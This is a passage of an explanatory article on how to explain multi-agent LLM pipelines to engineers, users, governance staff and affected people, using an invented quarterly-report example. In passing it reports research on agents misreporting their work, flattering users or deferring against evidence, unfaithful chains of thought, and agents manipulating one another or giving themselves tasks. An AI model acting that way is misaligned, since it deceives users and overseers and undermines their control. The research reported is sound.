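# Explaining pipelines of cooperating language models that run with little human control

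## What is an agentic pipeline, and what does explaining one involve?

An agentic pipeline is a computer system in which several language models work together on one task with little human control. A language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Builders turn a language model into an agent by giving it a role, tools such as a database query or a calculator, and some freedom to choose its next step. They then link several agents so that the output of one becomes the input of another. *Thoughts without Thinking* (Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Intel Labs, describes such pipelines as "multiple LLMs working in cooperation with minimal human control".

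In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) distinguish agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to. For example, an agent with access to a mail server can send an email that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send. Anyone who later wants to know why the agent sent it has to reconstruct what the system did. Casper and Mindermann report that the deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025, and they list auditability, legibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks.

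### An invented example: the quarterly report

In this example, a furniture maker publishes a short financial report every quarter, and four language models produce it. The table shows how one quarter's figures move through the pipeline. The company and the figures are invented.

| Model | Receives | Passes on | What a person could do here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching model | The request, and access to the accounts database | Current assets €48 million, current liabilities €32 million, revenue €90 million, operating profit €7.2 million | Compare the figures with the ledger |
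| Ratio model | The figures | Current ratio 1.5 (48 divided by 32), operating margin 8% | Rework a ratio by hand |
| Writing model | The ratios | A draft containing the sentence "The company can comfortably meet its short-term debts" | Question the word "comfortably" |
| Checking model | The draft and the ratios | An approval, or corrections for the writing model | Read the report before it goes out |

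A handoff is the point at which one model's output passes to the next. Each model works from little besides what the handoff contains. Neither the writing model nor the checking model receives the accounts, so the checking model can detect a sentence that contradicts a ratio, but it cannot detect that the figures came from the wrong quarter.

Stopping a pipeline at a handoff is technically easy. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes automatic checks between steps and agents that pause at checkpoints for a person's feedback. Nobody at the furniture company stops the pipeline, because it was built to save the day an accountant used to spend on the report, and re-reading every table would take most of that day. The finance director, the bank and the shareholders see the finished text.

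The execution trace is the stored record of a run's messages, tool calls, tool results and outputs, in order. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers design and improve such systems, defines it more exactly as a sequence with four entries per step: the state of the system, the action taken, the resulting observation and the cost. For the quarterly report, the trace would hold the database query, the rows it returned, the division of 48 by 32, every draft and the final approval.

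Some models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle whose short sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter typically writes that it needs the third side, works out the square root of 169 as 13, and adds the three lengths to get 30. A trace may include this text if the builder stores it. The software around the models records the trace, but a model generates the chain of thought, just as it generates the answer.

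### Fixed flows and planned flows

The four models in the example always run in the same order, because a developer wrote that order into the code. Yue and colleagues call this kind of design static. A static design can still contain branches, such as a rule that returns a rejected draft to the writing model once, as long as the developer writes them before any run begins.

Other pipelines have a planner, an agent that splits the task and decides which other agents run and in what order. If the furniture company used a planner, it might find in October that the company had bought a Polish subsidiary over the summer, then run the fetching model twice and add an agent to convert złoty into euros. In January it might choose a different arrangement. Anthropic uses "agents" only for systems in which models direct their own process and calls the fixed kind "workflows". The term "agentic pipeline"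 covers both.

Whether a pipeline follows a fixed flow or uses a planner affects when its structure can be explained. Yue and colleagues distinguish the template (the reusable design), the realized graph (the structure a particular run used) and the trace. In a fixed flow, the realized graph is the template or a branch of it that somebody wrote in advance. The furniture company could therefore tell its auditor in January which models would run in October and what each would receive, and the auditor could test the design beforehand. With a planner, the template may be just a list of permitted operations and a policy for combining them, so in January the company could explain only what might happen. Some planners settle the structure before the run starts. Others add, remove or rewire agents during the run, so the full route exists only once the run is over, and explaining it requires a record.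 The company would also have to explain why the planner chose that route, a question that doesn't arise with a fixed flow.

The advantage of fixed flows is limited, because someone who knows the sequence of steps in advance still does not know what the models will write at each one. The writing model might call a ratio of 1.5 "comfortable" one quarter and "adequate" the next. Fixed flows are also less flexible. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes hand-built pipelines as modular and somewhat interpretable, but rigid and brittle when circumstances change. The survey describes a shift toward models that learn in training to plan, use tools and manage memory without an outside script. If developers take that shift all the way, a single model would do the work of all four in the example, and there would no longer be separate handoff messages to inspect.

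### From opening the black box to asking who needs to know

Explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for making an AI system's behaviour understandable to people. Its best-known image is of researchers opening a black box to see what the system is doing and why. Human-centred XAI (HCXAI) starts instead with who needs the explanation and what they want to do with it. An engineer repairing the fetching model and a shareholder deciding whether to sell may both ask about the same sentence in a report, but the answer that helps one won't help the other.

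Much of this thinking developed in a series of workshops at CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction. The 2021 workshop focused largely on evaluating explanations. The 2022 workshop turned to the harm explanations can do, and the 2023 workshop to the infrastructure and life cycle around a model. By 2024 language models had hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the organisers asked whether explaining a model's internal workings was still a realistic goal.

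Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue in *Explainable AI Reloaded* that inspecting a model's internals is not a practical way to explain it to most users. Companies run the best-known models behind interfaces that do not let outsiders see the internals, and even with full access, most people could not make sense of the raw numbers. Ehsan and Riedl ask what a schoolboy who uses ChatGPT for his homework would gain from knowing what makes neuron #2142 activate. He needs to know when to distrust the output, which is hard even for experts. When they had ChatGPT summarise one of their own papers, it invented author names and added a third dimension to their two-dimensional framework, which the paper's own author nearly missed.

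Their alternative is to explain the system from outside the model, from its edges, and through its "seams".

An explanation can cover the people who use a model as well as the model itself. In an imagined case, an AI tool recommends a price to a salesman and lists the factors behind it. He accepts the price and loses the client. He might have bid differently had he seen that more than 65 percent of his colleagues had rejected the tool's prices, or that a director had sold to the same client at a loss during the pandemic. Ehsan and Riedl call such notes on who did what, when and why "social transparency". They cite a study of AI users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare in which the notes helped people judge how much to trust the AI.

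Working at the edges means probing inputs and outputs, for instance by breaking a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can verify. Seams are the places where a designer's assumptions fail to match the conditions of use. Showing people the seams is like giving them a map of the Wi-Fi dead zones in a house, which doesn't fix the dead zones but lets people avoid them. Ehsan and Riedl judge all of these by actionability, meaning what a person can do with the explanation.

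This argument holds up well for lay users, but it now looks too pessimistic about what anyone can learn from the inside of a model. Specialists have since traced parts of the internal computation in some models, and Barez and colleagues describe a case where this showed that a model had worked backwards from an answer planted in the prompt. But that kind of analysis needs access and training that the furniture company's finance director does not have.

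*Explainable AI Reloaded* addresses pipelines most directly in a brief remark that when builders chain a language model with other modules, people can inspect how the data changes between entering and leaving each module, even if the modules themselves stay opaque. In the quarterly report, they can do this at the handoffs, where anyone who can read a balance sheet can see that 48 and 32 went into the ratio model and 1.5 came out.

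Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2025) set the programme for the fifth workshop in *New Frontiers of Human-centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*. It covered civic participation, benchmarks, hallucinated explanations and audits. The sixth, on 13 April 2026, turned to agents. In the programme of CHI 2026, its organisers state that current XAI methods fail to address systems that plan over many steps, use tools with real consequences and coordinate with other systems, and that even the human-centred frameworks struggle. They say users need to understand the chain of actions an agent could set off, the risks involved, and why a response takes so long. A separate workshop at the same conference dealt with attribution. With older automation, workers could see which system handled each task and trace an outcome back to it. This is harder when a single interface sits in front of many coordinating agents.

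*Less Interaction But More Explanation*, a paper from the 2026 workshop, argues that routine back-and-forth will shrink as agents carry out whole workflows, but that communication for oversight has to grow because the agent now acts before anyone has asked it a question. The paper proposes explaining the actions taken, the uncertainty involved and the coordination between agents, and letting users decide which of these explanations to see and when. The argument is based on communication theory, and experiments are needed to test whether users would be better off.

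All of this is about explaining what agents do. Manuvinakurike and colleagues also find in the literature the idea of using agents to explain other models, which is a different task.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the finance director asks how far the sentence about short-term debts can be trusted, and the pipeline returns the answer "The checking model verified all figures against the accounts." That answer is false because the checking model never had the accounts, even though it is clear, relevant and reassuring.

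Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the standard distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can be either without being the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would have been warier of one that made no sense. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises a related worry that people come to over-rely on language models' reasoning when it is logical and coherent but starts from wrong facts.

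Readers cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it describes how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that readers who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

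Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation. The steps must matter to the answer, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the result. The answer must depend on the steps. The text must disclose every critical cause of the answer, and the reasoning should be sound. They illustrate the second condition with the triangle. If the prompt includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, so the written steps no longer account for the answer. The soundness condition fits awkwardly with the others, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would have to be unsound. Barez and colleagues concede this but still count soundness among the conditions they consider jointly necessary.

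An explanation doesn't have to mention every internal calculation. Any explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. Researchers haven't settled how to measure that degree. They cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary with the task and the model.

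Part of the problem is easier in a pipeline, because the trace can refute false claims about events. For example, the claim that the checking model verified the figures against the accounts is false, because the trace contains no database query from that model. The trace doesn't show why the writing model used the word "comfortably", since it records only the ratio of 1.5 that the model received and the sentence it produced, not what happened inside the model.

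## Who needs an explanation, and what do they ask?

Suppose the furniture company's fetching model mistakenly retrieves the 30 June balance sheet for a report on the quarter that ended on 30 September. Between those dates, current assets fell to €44 million and current liabilities rose to €40 million, so the true current ratio is 1.1. The report gives a ratio of 1.5 and includes the sentence "The company can comfortably meet its short-term debts". Several readers have reason to ask about that sentence, and they have different decisions to make.

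| Reader | In the example | Main questions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | The finance director | What did the pipeline do, and what did nobody check? | Publish the report or hold it back |
| Builder | The engineer who maintains the pipeline | Which step went wrong, and will it happen again? | What to repair |
| Domain expert | An accountant | What went into the ratio, and does it justify the wording? | Accept or correct the statement |
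| Person responsible for governance | The head of risk | Which agents exist, who owns them, and what can they reach? | Allow, restrict or shut down the pipeline |
| Affected person | A timber supplier who sells to the company on credit | What does the sentence rest on, and who will correct it? | Keep giving credit, ask for cash, or complain |
| Another model | The checking model | Does the draft match the evidence? | Pass the draft or return it |

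### End users

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what someone using a long-running agent needs to know: what it is doing now, why it made a decision, which tools it used and with what inputs, where to step in, and whether an action can be undone. Little of this matters to the finance director when she is about to sign. A useful answer for her would be "These figures are from 30 June. Nobody has compared them with the ledger." She could then delay the report and ask for the right balance sheet.

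Agents sometimes misreport their work to users. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents mishandling delegated work and found 6,623 instances. In about a tenth of these, the agent had misreported its own actions. For example, one agent reported a job done, but the user found that it had left one of 15 files unchanged. Most of the forums were about coding or running models at home, so these figures are not failure rates for agents in general.

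The same researchers then showed short failure scenarios to 73 experienced users. The failures participants judged most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Participants often didn't recall failures they had experienced. When asked at the start to describe one, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it had encountered it. Interviews that only ask people what they want explained probably miss needs in the same way.

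Technical skill helps less than one might expect. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the agents they use and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 73 percent said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, but 63 percent had doubts about actions that agents reported taking. The interviews suggest that this is because people felt they understood what they could inspect, such as changed files, logs and outputs, but were much less sure about the rest. One said of sub-agents working at the same time that "you can't really perceive that". *Less Interaction But More Explanation* calls for interfaces that explain this coordination.

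Users also differ in what they want to hand over. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made separate judgements about how much work an AI should do, how closely they should stay involved, how far it should lead, and who should make the important decisions. Some valued taking part for its own sake. A finance director who delegates the arithmetic but cares about the wording will want to know where the word "comfortably" came from. If she has delegated the wording too, she may want to hear only about exceptions.

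### Users who cannot check by looking

Many users make up for a poor explanation by looking at the result. For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people in the United States who rely on screen readers and use tools such as ChatGPT and Be My AI, which describes photographs.

Participants often blamed themselves when a description was wrong. One put such errors down to bad lighting or holding the camera too close, and summed it up as "garbage in, garbage out". That was probably right sometimes, but the tool gave no feedback on picture quality, so the participant could not tell whether the photograph or the model had caused an error, and did not suspect the model.

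Participants had devised their own checks. One scanned the barcode on a can of beans, then checked whether the AI also described beans. Another took three or four photographs from different angles and believed the answer if it stayed the same. When the AI behaved oddly with money or documents, one participant called a human volunteer instead. People took more care when the stakes were higher. One double-checked medicine but did not care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi.

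Participants preferred conversation to a fixed description, ideally a short answer with the option of asking for more. One liked being able to ask whether a shirt was really red and hear that, on a closer look, it was maroon. Sakib and colleagues see this as a way for users to contest an answer. This is a weak check, because someone who can't see the shirt can't tell whether the tool looked again or just changed its answer because they questioned it. In a study by Mittal and colleagues, 15 of the 17 people who rated this kind of failure had encountered an agent that deferred to the user against the evidence. A barcode is a better check because it doesn't come from the model.

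These findings concern tools that answer one question at a time. Sakib and colleagues argue that they extend to agents, because users can't check a scheduling decision by taking three photographs of it, and asking a volunteer doesn't help once the agent has sent the message. They recommend that agents distinguish bad input from model error at every step, and ask before doing anything irreversible. Six interviews can't show how common self-blame is, but the mechanism they describe doesn't depend on eyesight. The finance director never sees the database query either, and might think she worded her request badly. A message such as "You asked for the third quarter, but the fetching model retrieved the second" would help her.

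### Builders and domain experts

The engineer needs the query, the rows it returned, and a way to rerun the pipeline from that handoff. Suppose the query was for "the latest closed quarter", and the accountants had not yet closed the books for September. The engineer would then know what to change and that the error will return whenever the report runs before the books are closed.

Finding a particular query in a run may take a while. Developers interviewed for *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) described tasks in which agents exchanged 50 to 100 or more long messages. The developers saved these messages to a single text file and read them afterwards. They wanted to pause a run at a chosen point, inspect each agent, and replay the messages one at a time. Practitioners interviewed for *XAgen* (2025) also wanted to track each agent's contribution.

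Correcting the date does not answer the accountant's question. Suppose €24 million of the €44 million in current assets is unsold furniture. Without it, the company has €20 million to set against €40 million of short-term debt, a ratio of 0.5. An accountant who knows how slowly furniture sells would not write "comfortably", even though every model did its arithmetic correctly. She needs to know which accounts went into the ratio, which formula the model applied, and whether the writing model had any instruction on when to use the word, but she doesn't need the 50 messages. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) treats human oversight as essential in finance even where automated tools improve decisions. That oversight has to include judgements such as whether "comfortably" is justified.

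### The person responsible for governance

The head of risk has questions long before a report goes wrong. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance practitioners and experts in companies expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives with a say in AI governance.

A central fear among interviewees was "agent sprawl". Low-code tools let employees without technical training build agents, and some companies now have thousands that nobody monitors. These agents duplicate each other's work and use up resources. Interviewees also worried about chains, in which a company's agent contacts an outside agent that in turn contacts others without authorisation. Data could leak, or one agent could manipulate another, too far down the chain for anyone to notice.

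Permissions make this worse, because an agent usually runs with the access rights of whoever created it. A governance professional in healthcare said that a colleague with access to patient records could build and share an agent that gave all its users access to those records. At the furniture company, the financial controller might have set up the fetching model under her own login, which also gives access to the payroll. Anyone allowed to send the pipeline a request could then ask it for salaries. Interviewees also feared that an agent might keep giving itself tasks with no clear owner to stop it.

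Some of what they wanted explained exists at design time, before an agent runs:

- an inventory of agents, with their owners, locations and status
- a card describing each agent
- a graph of the tools and other agents that each one connects to, directly and at one or two removes.

At run time they wanted a record of the agent's decisions and tool calls, along with who made the request, how the agent authenticated itself, and which permissions were active. They also wanted live monitoring and a way to stop an agent that drifts from its task. In the survey, 80 percent of executives rated automatic blocks on policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76 percent gave audit trails the same rating.

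The "Agentic AI Card" is a prototype based on these requests. Interviewees compared such a card to a nutrition label. The card lists the agent's owner, developer, inputs, outputs, abilities, expected behaviour, risk assessment and degree of autonomy, as well as the tools and other agents it interacts with. It also gives evidence that the agent has no more access than it needs. Elsayed and Jones mocked up a card for an agent that monitors security. They propose that software fill in such cards from the agent platforms and update them with test results.

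A card for the furniture company's checking model would list two inputs, the draft and the ratios. The head of risk could see from the card, months before the autumn report, that the accounts are missing, and could require access to them before approving the pipeline. She also needs the run-time record, because the card would not show that a particular run used June's figures.

Both authors work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank the company's governance experts for shaping the findings. They report no trial of the card. The study is therefore better evidence of what worries people in this profession than of what would help them. The interviewees also valued run-time traces for showing the "reasoning steps" behind a decision, which assumes that an agent's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached that decision.

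### People affected by the outcome

The timber supplier read in the report that the company could comfortably pay its debts, so he shipped a load of oak on 60 days' credit. He had not asked for the report and has never heard of the pipeline.

*Information That Matters* (2024) collected questions from people with little knowledge of AI about two systems, one that predicts employment and one that monitors health. The questions fell into four groups: the data, the system's context, its use, and its technical specifications. People's questions depended partly on the risks and benefits they already saw in the system. These participants were asking in order to decide whether to adopt the system, but the supplier never had that choice.

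He can still decide whether to send the next load. To decide, he needs to know that the published ratio was out of date, that the correct ratio is 1.1, whether a person read the report before it went out, and whom to contact. The number of models involved matters much less to him. Whether the company must tell him any of this is a legal question.

*Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from earlier critics that designers and institutions often define what "users need", when the affected people should. The research on agents supports this warning. Mittal, Salerno, Elsayed and their colleagues all questioned people who use, build or oversee agents, which leaves out affected people such as the supplier, who does none of these things.

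### Models that check other models' work

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as the person or AI that issues the initial request, and notes that in systems with several agents, the users are commonly other agents. People also use other tools or agents to check an agent's work, as 39 percent of respondents did in the survey by Salerno and colleagues.

A checking model's instructions supply the questions it asks about a draft, and its inputs determine which of them it can answer. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) built a system in which three language models explain a medical prediction to a chosen audience. One plans the text, another writes it, and a third reviews it. The evidence comes from SHAP, a method that scores how much each factor, such as age or blood pressure, raised or lowered a prediction. In one stroke case,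 the draft for the patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had lowered it. The reviewing model gave the draft two points out of five and returned it with instructions for correction.

It could do this because it had the SHAP scores as well as the draft. The furniture company's checking model has only the ratios, which match the text. It needs each figure in a fixed format, with the source, the date of the balance sheet and the period requested. Even ordinary code could then detect a mismatch between June and September. A fluent note from the fetching model that it had "retrieved the latest figures" would be worse than no note, because the checking model might accept it.

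### Can one explanation serve two audiences?

*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes three levels of explanation, illustrated with loan applications. The algorithmic level gives developers and researchers explanations drawn from the model and from knowledge of the field, such as scores for how much each item in the application counted. At the human-centred level, experts such as bankers question and refine these explanations. The social level puts the refined explanations into plain language for lay users and the public, and also covers fairness and accountability. Each level builds on those below it, so all three rest on the same evidence.

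That last idea is the scheme's strength, and it applies to pipelines too, but the way the scheme sorts audiences suits them less well. Bello and colleagues count company owners and regulators among the audiences but give them no level of their own. The head of risk's inventory also has to exist before there is any prediction to explain. Herrera and colleagues later add roles defined by a duty of oversight. The scheme also puts end users and affected people together at the social level, although the finance director can stop the report and the supplier can't.

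Musicco and colleagues come closest to testing whether one text can serve two audiences. Their system writes separate versions for patients, clinicians and data scientists from the same evidence. Three language models ranked these versions, along with texts from rival systems, for each audience. On a scale where zero is average, the patient version scored 6.27 when ranked for patients and −4.88 when ranked for data scientists. At those scores, it would beat an average text more than 99 times in 100 for patients and less than once in 100 for data scientists.

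The patient version leaves out every measured value. It moves up factors that a patient can change, such as body mass index, and moves down fixed ones, such as age. It conveyed the direction of a factor's influence correctly only about 70 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the data scientist's version. Plain language did not make that loss necessary, since a simpler system that just told a model to write for a patient got the direction right 99 percent of the time and came second in the patient ranking.

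Models produced these rankings. Musicco and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, five from each audience, but each person read only the version meant for them, so nobody compared versions. The five lay readers found theirs easy to understand (4.2 out of 5) but were neutral on whether it increased their trust (3.0). The judges agreed so little on which text was best for clinicians that "clinician" may be too broad an audience to write for.

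A builder's log is harder to give to an end user than a data scientist's summary. *From Conversation to Orchestration* (Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares six well-known multi-agent systems. Five were for developers only, and most offered a running log as the way to follow what the agents did. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes how users reacted to unfamiliar tools. Agents asked to make slides wrote them in HTML, the code behind web pages. This surprised one participant, and another felt left out and doubted that the agent would succeed.

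If the engineer sent the finance director the full log of the autumn run, the date 30 June would appear in one returned row among dozens of messages. The log would be complete, but she would not know which line mattered or what to do about it. She would also have trouble noticing that the run never included a check against the ledger. The log records only the steps that were taken, so only a reader who already expects that check will see that it is missing. The short warning that suits her would be useless to the engineer, who needs the query.

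Some facts help nearly everyone. If the published report had printed "as of 30 June" beside the ratio, the finance director, the accountant and the supplier could all have caught the error, and so could the checking model if its instructions mentioned dates. For other information, it is more practical to keep one record and write separate explanations from it for different readers. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) uses the same trace to produce a step-by-step report for auditing and a short narrative for end users, so an auditor can check the narrative against the report.

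## Why do methods made for single predictions fall short?

The best-known explanation methods account for one prediction at a time, so they don't use records such as a pipeline's execution trace. According to the survey *Transparency in Agentic AI*, most explainability research still deals with static or single-step outputs.

### A prediction and a run

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho et al., 2026) represents the older setting of single predictions as y = f(x), where a trained model f maps an input x to an output y. For example, a bank's model might use a company's current ratio and operating margin (x) to estimate the probability that it will repay a loan (y). The model may go through many internal steps, but an explanation only has to connect one fixed input to one output.

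An agent's run is a longer object, which they call a trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ)

τ (tau) stands for the whole run, and the subscripts number its steps, ending at n. At step t, sₜ is the agent's state, including its memory and whatever it has retrieved so far, aₜ is the action it takes, such as a tool call, and oₜ is the observation it gets back. When the furniture company's fetching model retrieved the wrong balance sheet, s₀ held the request for third-quarter figures, a₀ was the query for "the latest closed quarter", and o₀ was the row dated 30 June. The next state, s₁, contained that row, and every later step depended on it. Whether the run succeeded depends on the whole sequence.

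### What feature attribution computes

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a share of the output. Suppose the bank's model makes these estimates for one company when it knows some, all or none of the figures:

| What the model knows | Estimated chance of repayment |
|---|---|
| Neither figure | 60% |
| Current ratio only | 75% |
| Operating margin only | 70% |
| Both figures | 95% |

SHAP, which Musicco and colleagues used for their medical predictions, is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It averages how much a feature changes the estimate over every order in which the features could be added. Adding the current ratio first raises the estimate from 60 to 75 percent, a gain of 15 points. Adding it after the margin raises the estimate from 70 to 95 percent, a gain of 25 points. Its score is the average, 20 points. The margin adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if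 it comes second, so it scores 15. The two scores add up to the 35 points between 60 and 95 percent.

The general formula, as Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) give it in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (|N| − |C| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, N is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group C that leaves out i. The term v(C) is the model's output when it has only the features in C, so the second bracket is what i adds to that group. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the group C comes before i. With two features, this share is always one half.

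LIME, another widely used method, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single input and takes its scores from the simple model.

Such scores show a loan officer that the ratio counted for more than the margin, but not whether the ratio itself is correct. If the bank had copied an outdated ratio of 1.5 from the furniture company's report, SHAP would still credit it with 20 points, and the result wouldn't reveal the error. Chaduvula and colleagues list other questions people ask about a run: why an agent chose a tool, abandoned a strategy, carried a mistaken state forward or failed to recover from an error. Explaining a choice of tool, for instance, requires knowing which other tools the agent could have used and what information it had at the time, and scores for the words in a prompt don't provide either.

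### Scoring the models and steps in a run

SHAP and LIME could be extended to a pipeline by treating its parts as the features. The review *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) regards these methods as a starting point for systems of several agents, where a "feature" might be a signal from another agent. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that SHAP needs a meaningful value for every combination of parts, but most combinations of a pipeline's parts do not work at all.

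The four models behind the quarterly report form 16 combinations, but only two produce a report: all four models, or all but the checking model. Without the fetching model there is nothing to divide, and without the writing model there is no text. If a finished report counts as 1 and no report as 0, the fetching, ratio and writing models each score one third and the checking model scores zero. They would get the same scores in a quarter when the figures were right, so the scores don't explain what went wrong.

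Shapley values can divide a joint result among parts that depend on each other, as they do here, so Zhu and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that SHAP cannot assign credit meaningfully among such parts. But the resulting split of one third each doesn't help the engineer.

She would learn more by scoring the report's accuracy and replacing one model at a time with a competent person. But Jiang and colleagues point out that reruns take a lot of computation, and that any change can alter what the later models receive and write. Their own method analyses a single finished run, tracing the content of the answer back through the messages. In a medical question-answering system with three agents, it needed 85.7 percent fewer model calls than a full Shapley calculation. The two methods ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 means the same order. Their method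 uses a language model to decide which passage supports which, and they do not claim that this question has only one correct answer. They also found that agents which contribute little can do a lot of damage when they fail, so a contribution score is a poor guide to blame.

*AgentSHAP* (2025) has a similar limitation. It scores an agent's tools by giving the agent only some of them and measuring how similar its response is to the one it gives with all of them. The accounts database would score highly whether it returned June's figures or September's.

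Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to explaining a run in *The Why Behind the Action* because they take the order of events into account. They start from an action the agent took, replay the history before it, and measure after each step the probability the model assigns to that action. A step that makes the action much more probable gets a high score, and they then test individual sentences within that step. In one illustration, a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent issues a refund. No step failed, but the method traces the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

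This method answers a "why" question about an action, but the evidence for it comes from eight cases that Qian and colleagues constructed, all using one open model. It also needs the probability that the model assigns to an action already taken, which the provider of a closed model may not reveal. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) have since assembled more than 1,300 annotated runs for testing such methods. They note that many steps may separate an action from its cause.

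### A test on job adverts, airline bookings and web tasks

Chaduvula and colleagues tested older and newer kinds of explanation, each in its own setting. For single predictions, they trained two small models to sort online job adverts into IT and non-IT. The word "software" pushed predictions toward IT, and "accounting" pushed them away. The researchers then altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the same words still ranked as most important. On a stability scale where 1 means an unchanged ranking, a logistic regression based on word frequencies scored 0.86 and a small neural network scored 0.61.

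The higher score comes from the logistic regression, where such a method is least needed because anyone can read the weight of each word directly from the model. Stability also doesn't establish faithfulness, since a method could produce the same wrong ranking every time.

The agent runs came from two existing benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline sets customer-service tasks such as rebooking or cancelling a flight, and an agent using OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 28 of 50. AssistantBench sets tasks that require gathering information across websites, and an agent using GPT-4.1 succeeded in 2 of 33. Another model, GPT-5, judged the trace of each run without access to the outcome and flagged violations of six rules. The table shows how often it flagged violations in the airline tasks.

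| Rule | Flagged in failed runs | Flagged in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a consistent record of the task's state | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Act in line with the user's goal | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Follow a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Notice errors and recover from them | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Choose suitable tools | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Call tools correctly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

State inconsistency was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5 percent of the runs flagged for state inconsistency and 73.5 percent of the others. Chaduvula and colleagues describe a failure that develops slowly. The agent works from an outdated constraint or loses track of an item, but its early steps look reasonable, and a later tool call can no longer be corrected. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs than in failed ones, perhaps because agents can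 recover from them.

These results are based on few runs. The percentages for state inconsistency correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but the same paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. If the judge had wrongly flagged three failed runs and missed the inconsistency in three successful ones, the ratio between the two percentages would drop from 2.7 to about 1.3.

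AssistantBench provides even less evidence, because only two runs succeeded. The judge flagged poor tool choice in 48.4 percent of the failed runs and in neither successful run, and the paper treats this as a decisive kind of error. But even if tool choice were unrelated to success, there would be a more than one-in-four chance that neither successful run was flagged. The judge also flagged both successful runs for departing from the user's goal, which is odd because they completed the task.

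To compare the two approaches on the same runs, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one per rule, and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. SHAP ranked acting on the user's goal, state consistency and correct tool calls as the most influential, and the other three as much less influential. This ranking shows what the prediction depends on across all the runs, but not at which step a particular run went wrong.

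They conclude that attribution cannot reliably diagnose such failures, whereas flags based on traces can. The first claim follows partly from the design, because they applied SHAP only to the judge's six labels, which contain no steps for SHAP to find, and never to the agent's own decisions. The second claim depends on the judge, which they could not check because they had no independent record of where each run went wrong. They acknowledge that the flags mostly support correlations, that the judge is subjective, and that the results may not carry over to several agents working together. The experiment does show why an engineer would want the trace, since a flag next to the relevant messages gives her somewhere to look that an average over fifty runs does not.

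### Why explanations of the parts do not add up

Suppose the furniture company splits the fetching between two models, one for current assets and one for current liabilities, and asks both for the latest closed figures. By mid-October, the accountants have closed September's books for assets. They keep the books for liabilities open longer because suppliers' invoices arrive late, so the latest closed figure for liabilities is from June. The first model returns €44 million for September's assets, and the second returns €32 million for June's liabilities. The ratio model divides them and gets 1.4, which matches neither the June ratio of 1.5 nor the September ratio of 1.1.

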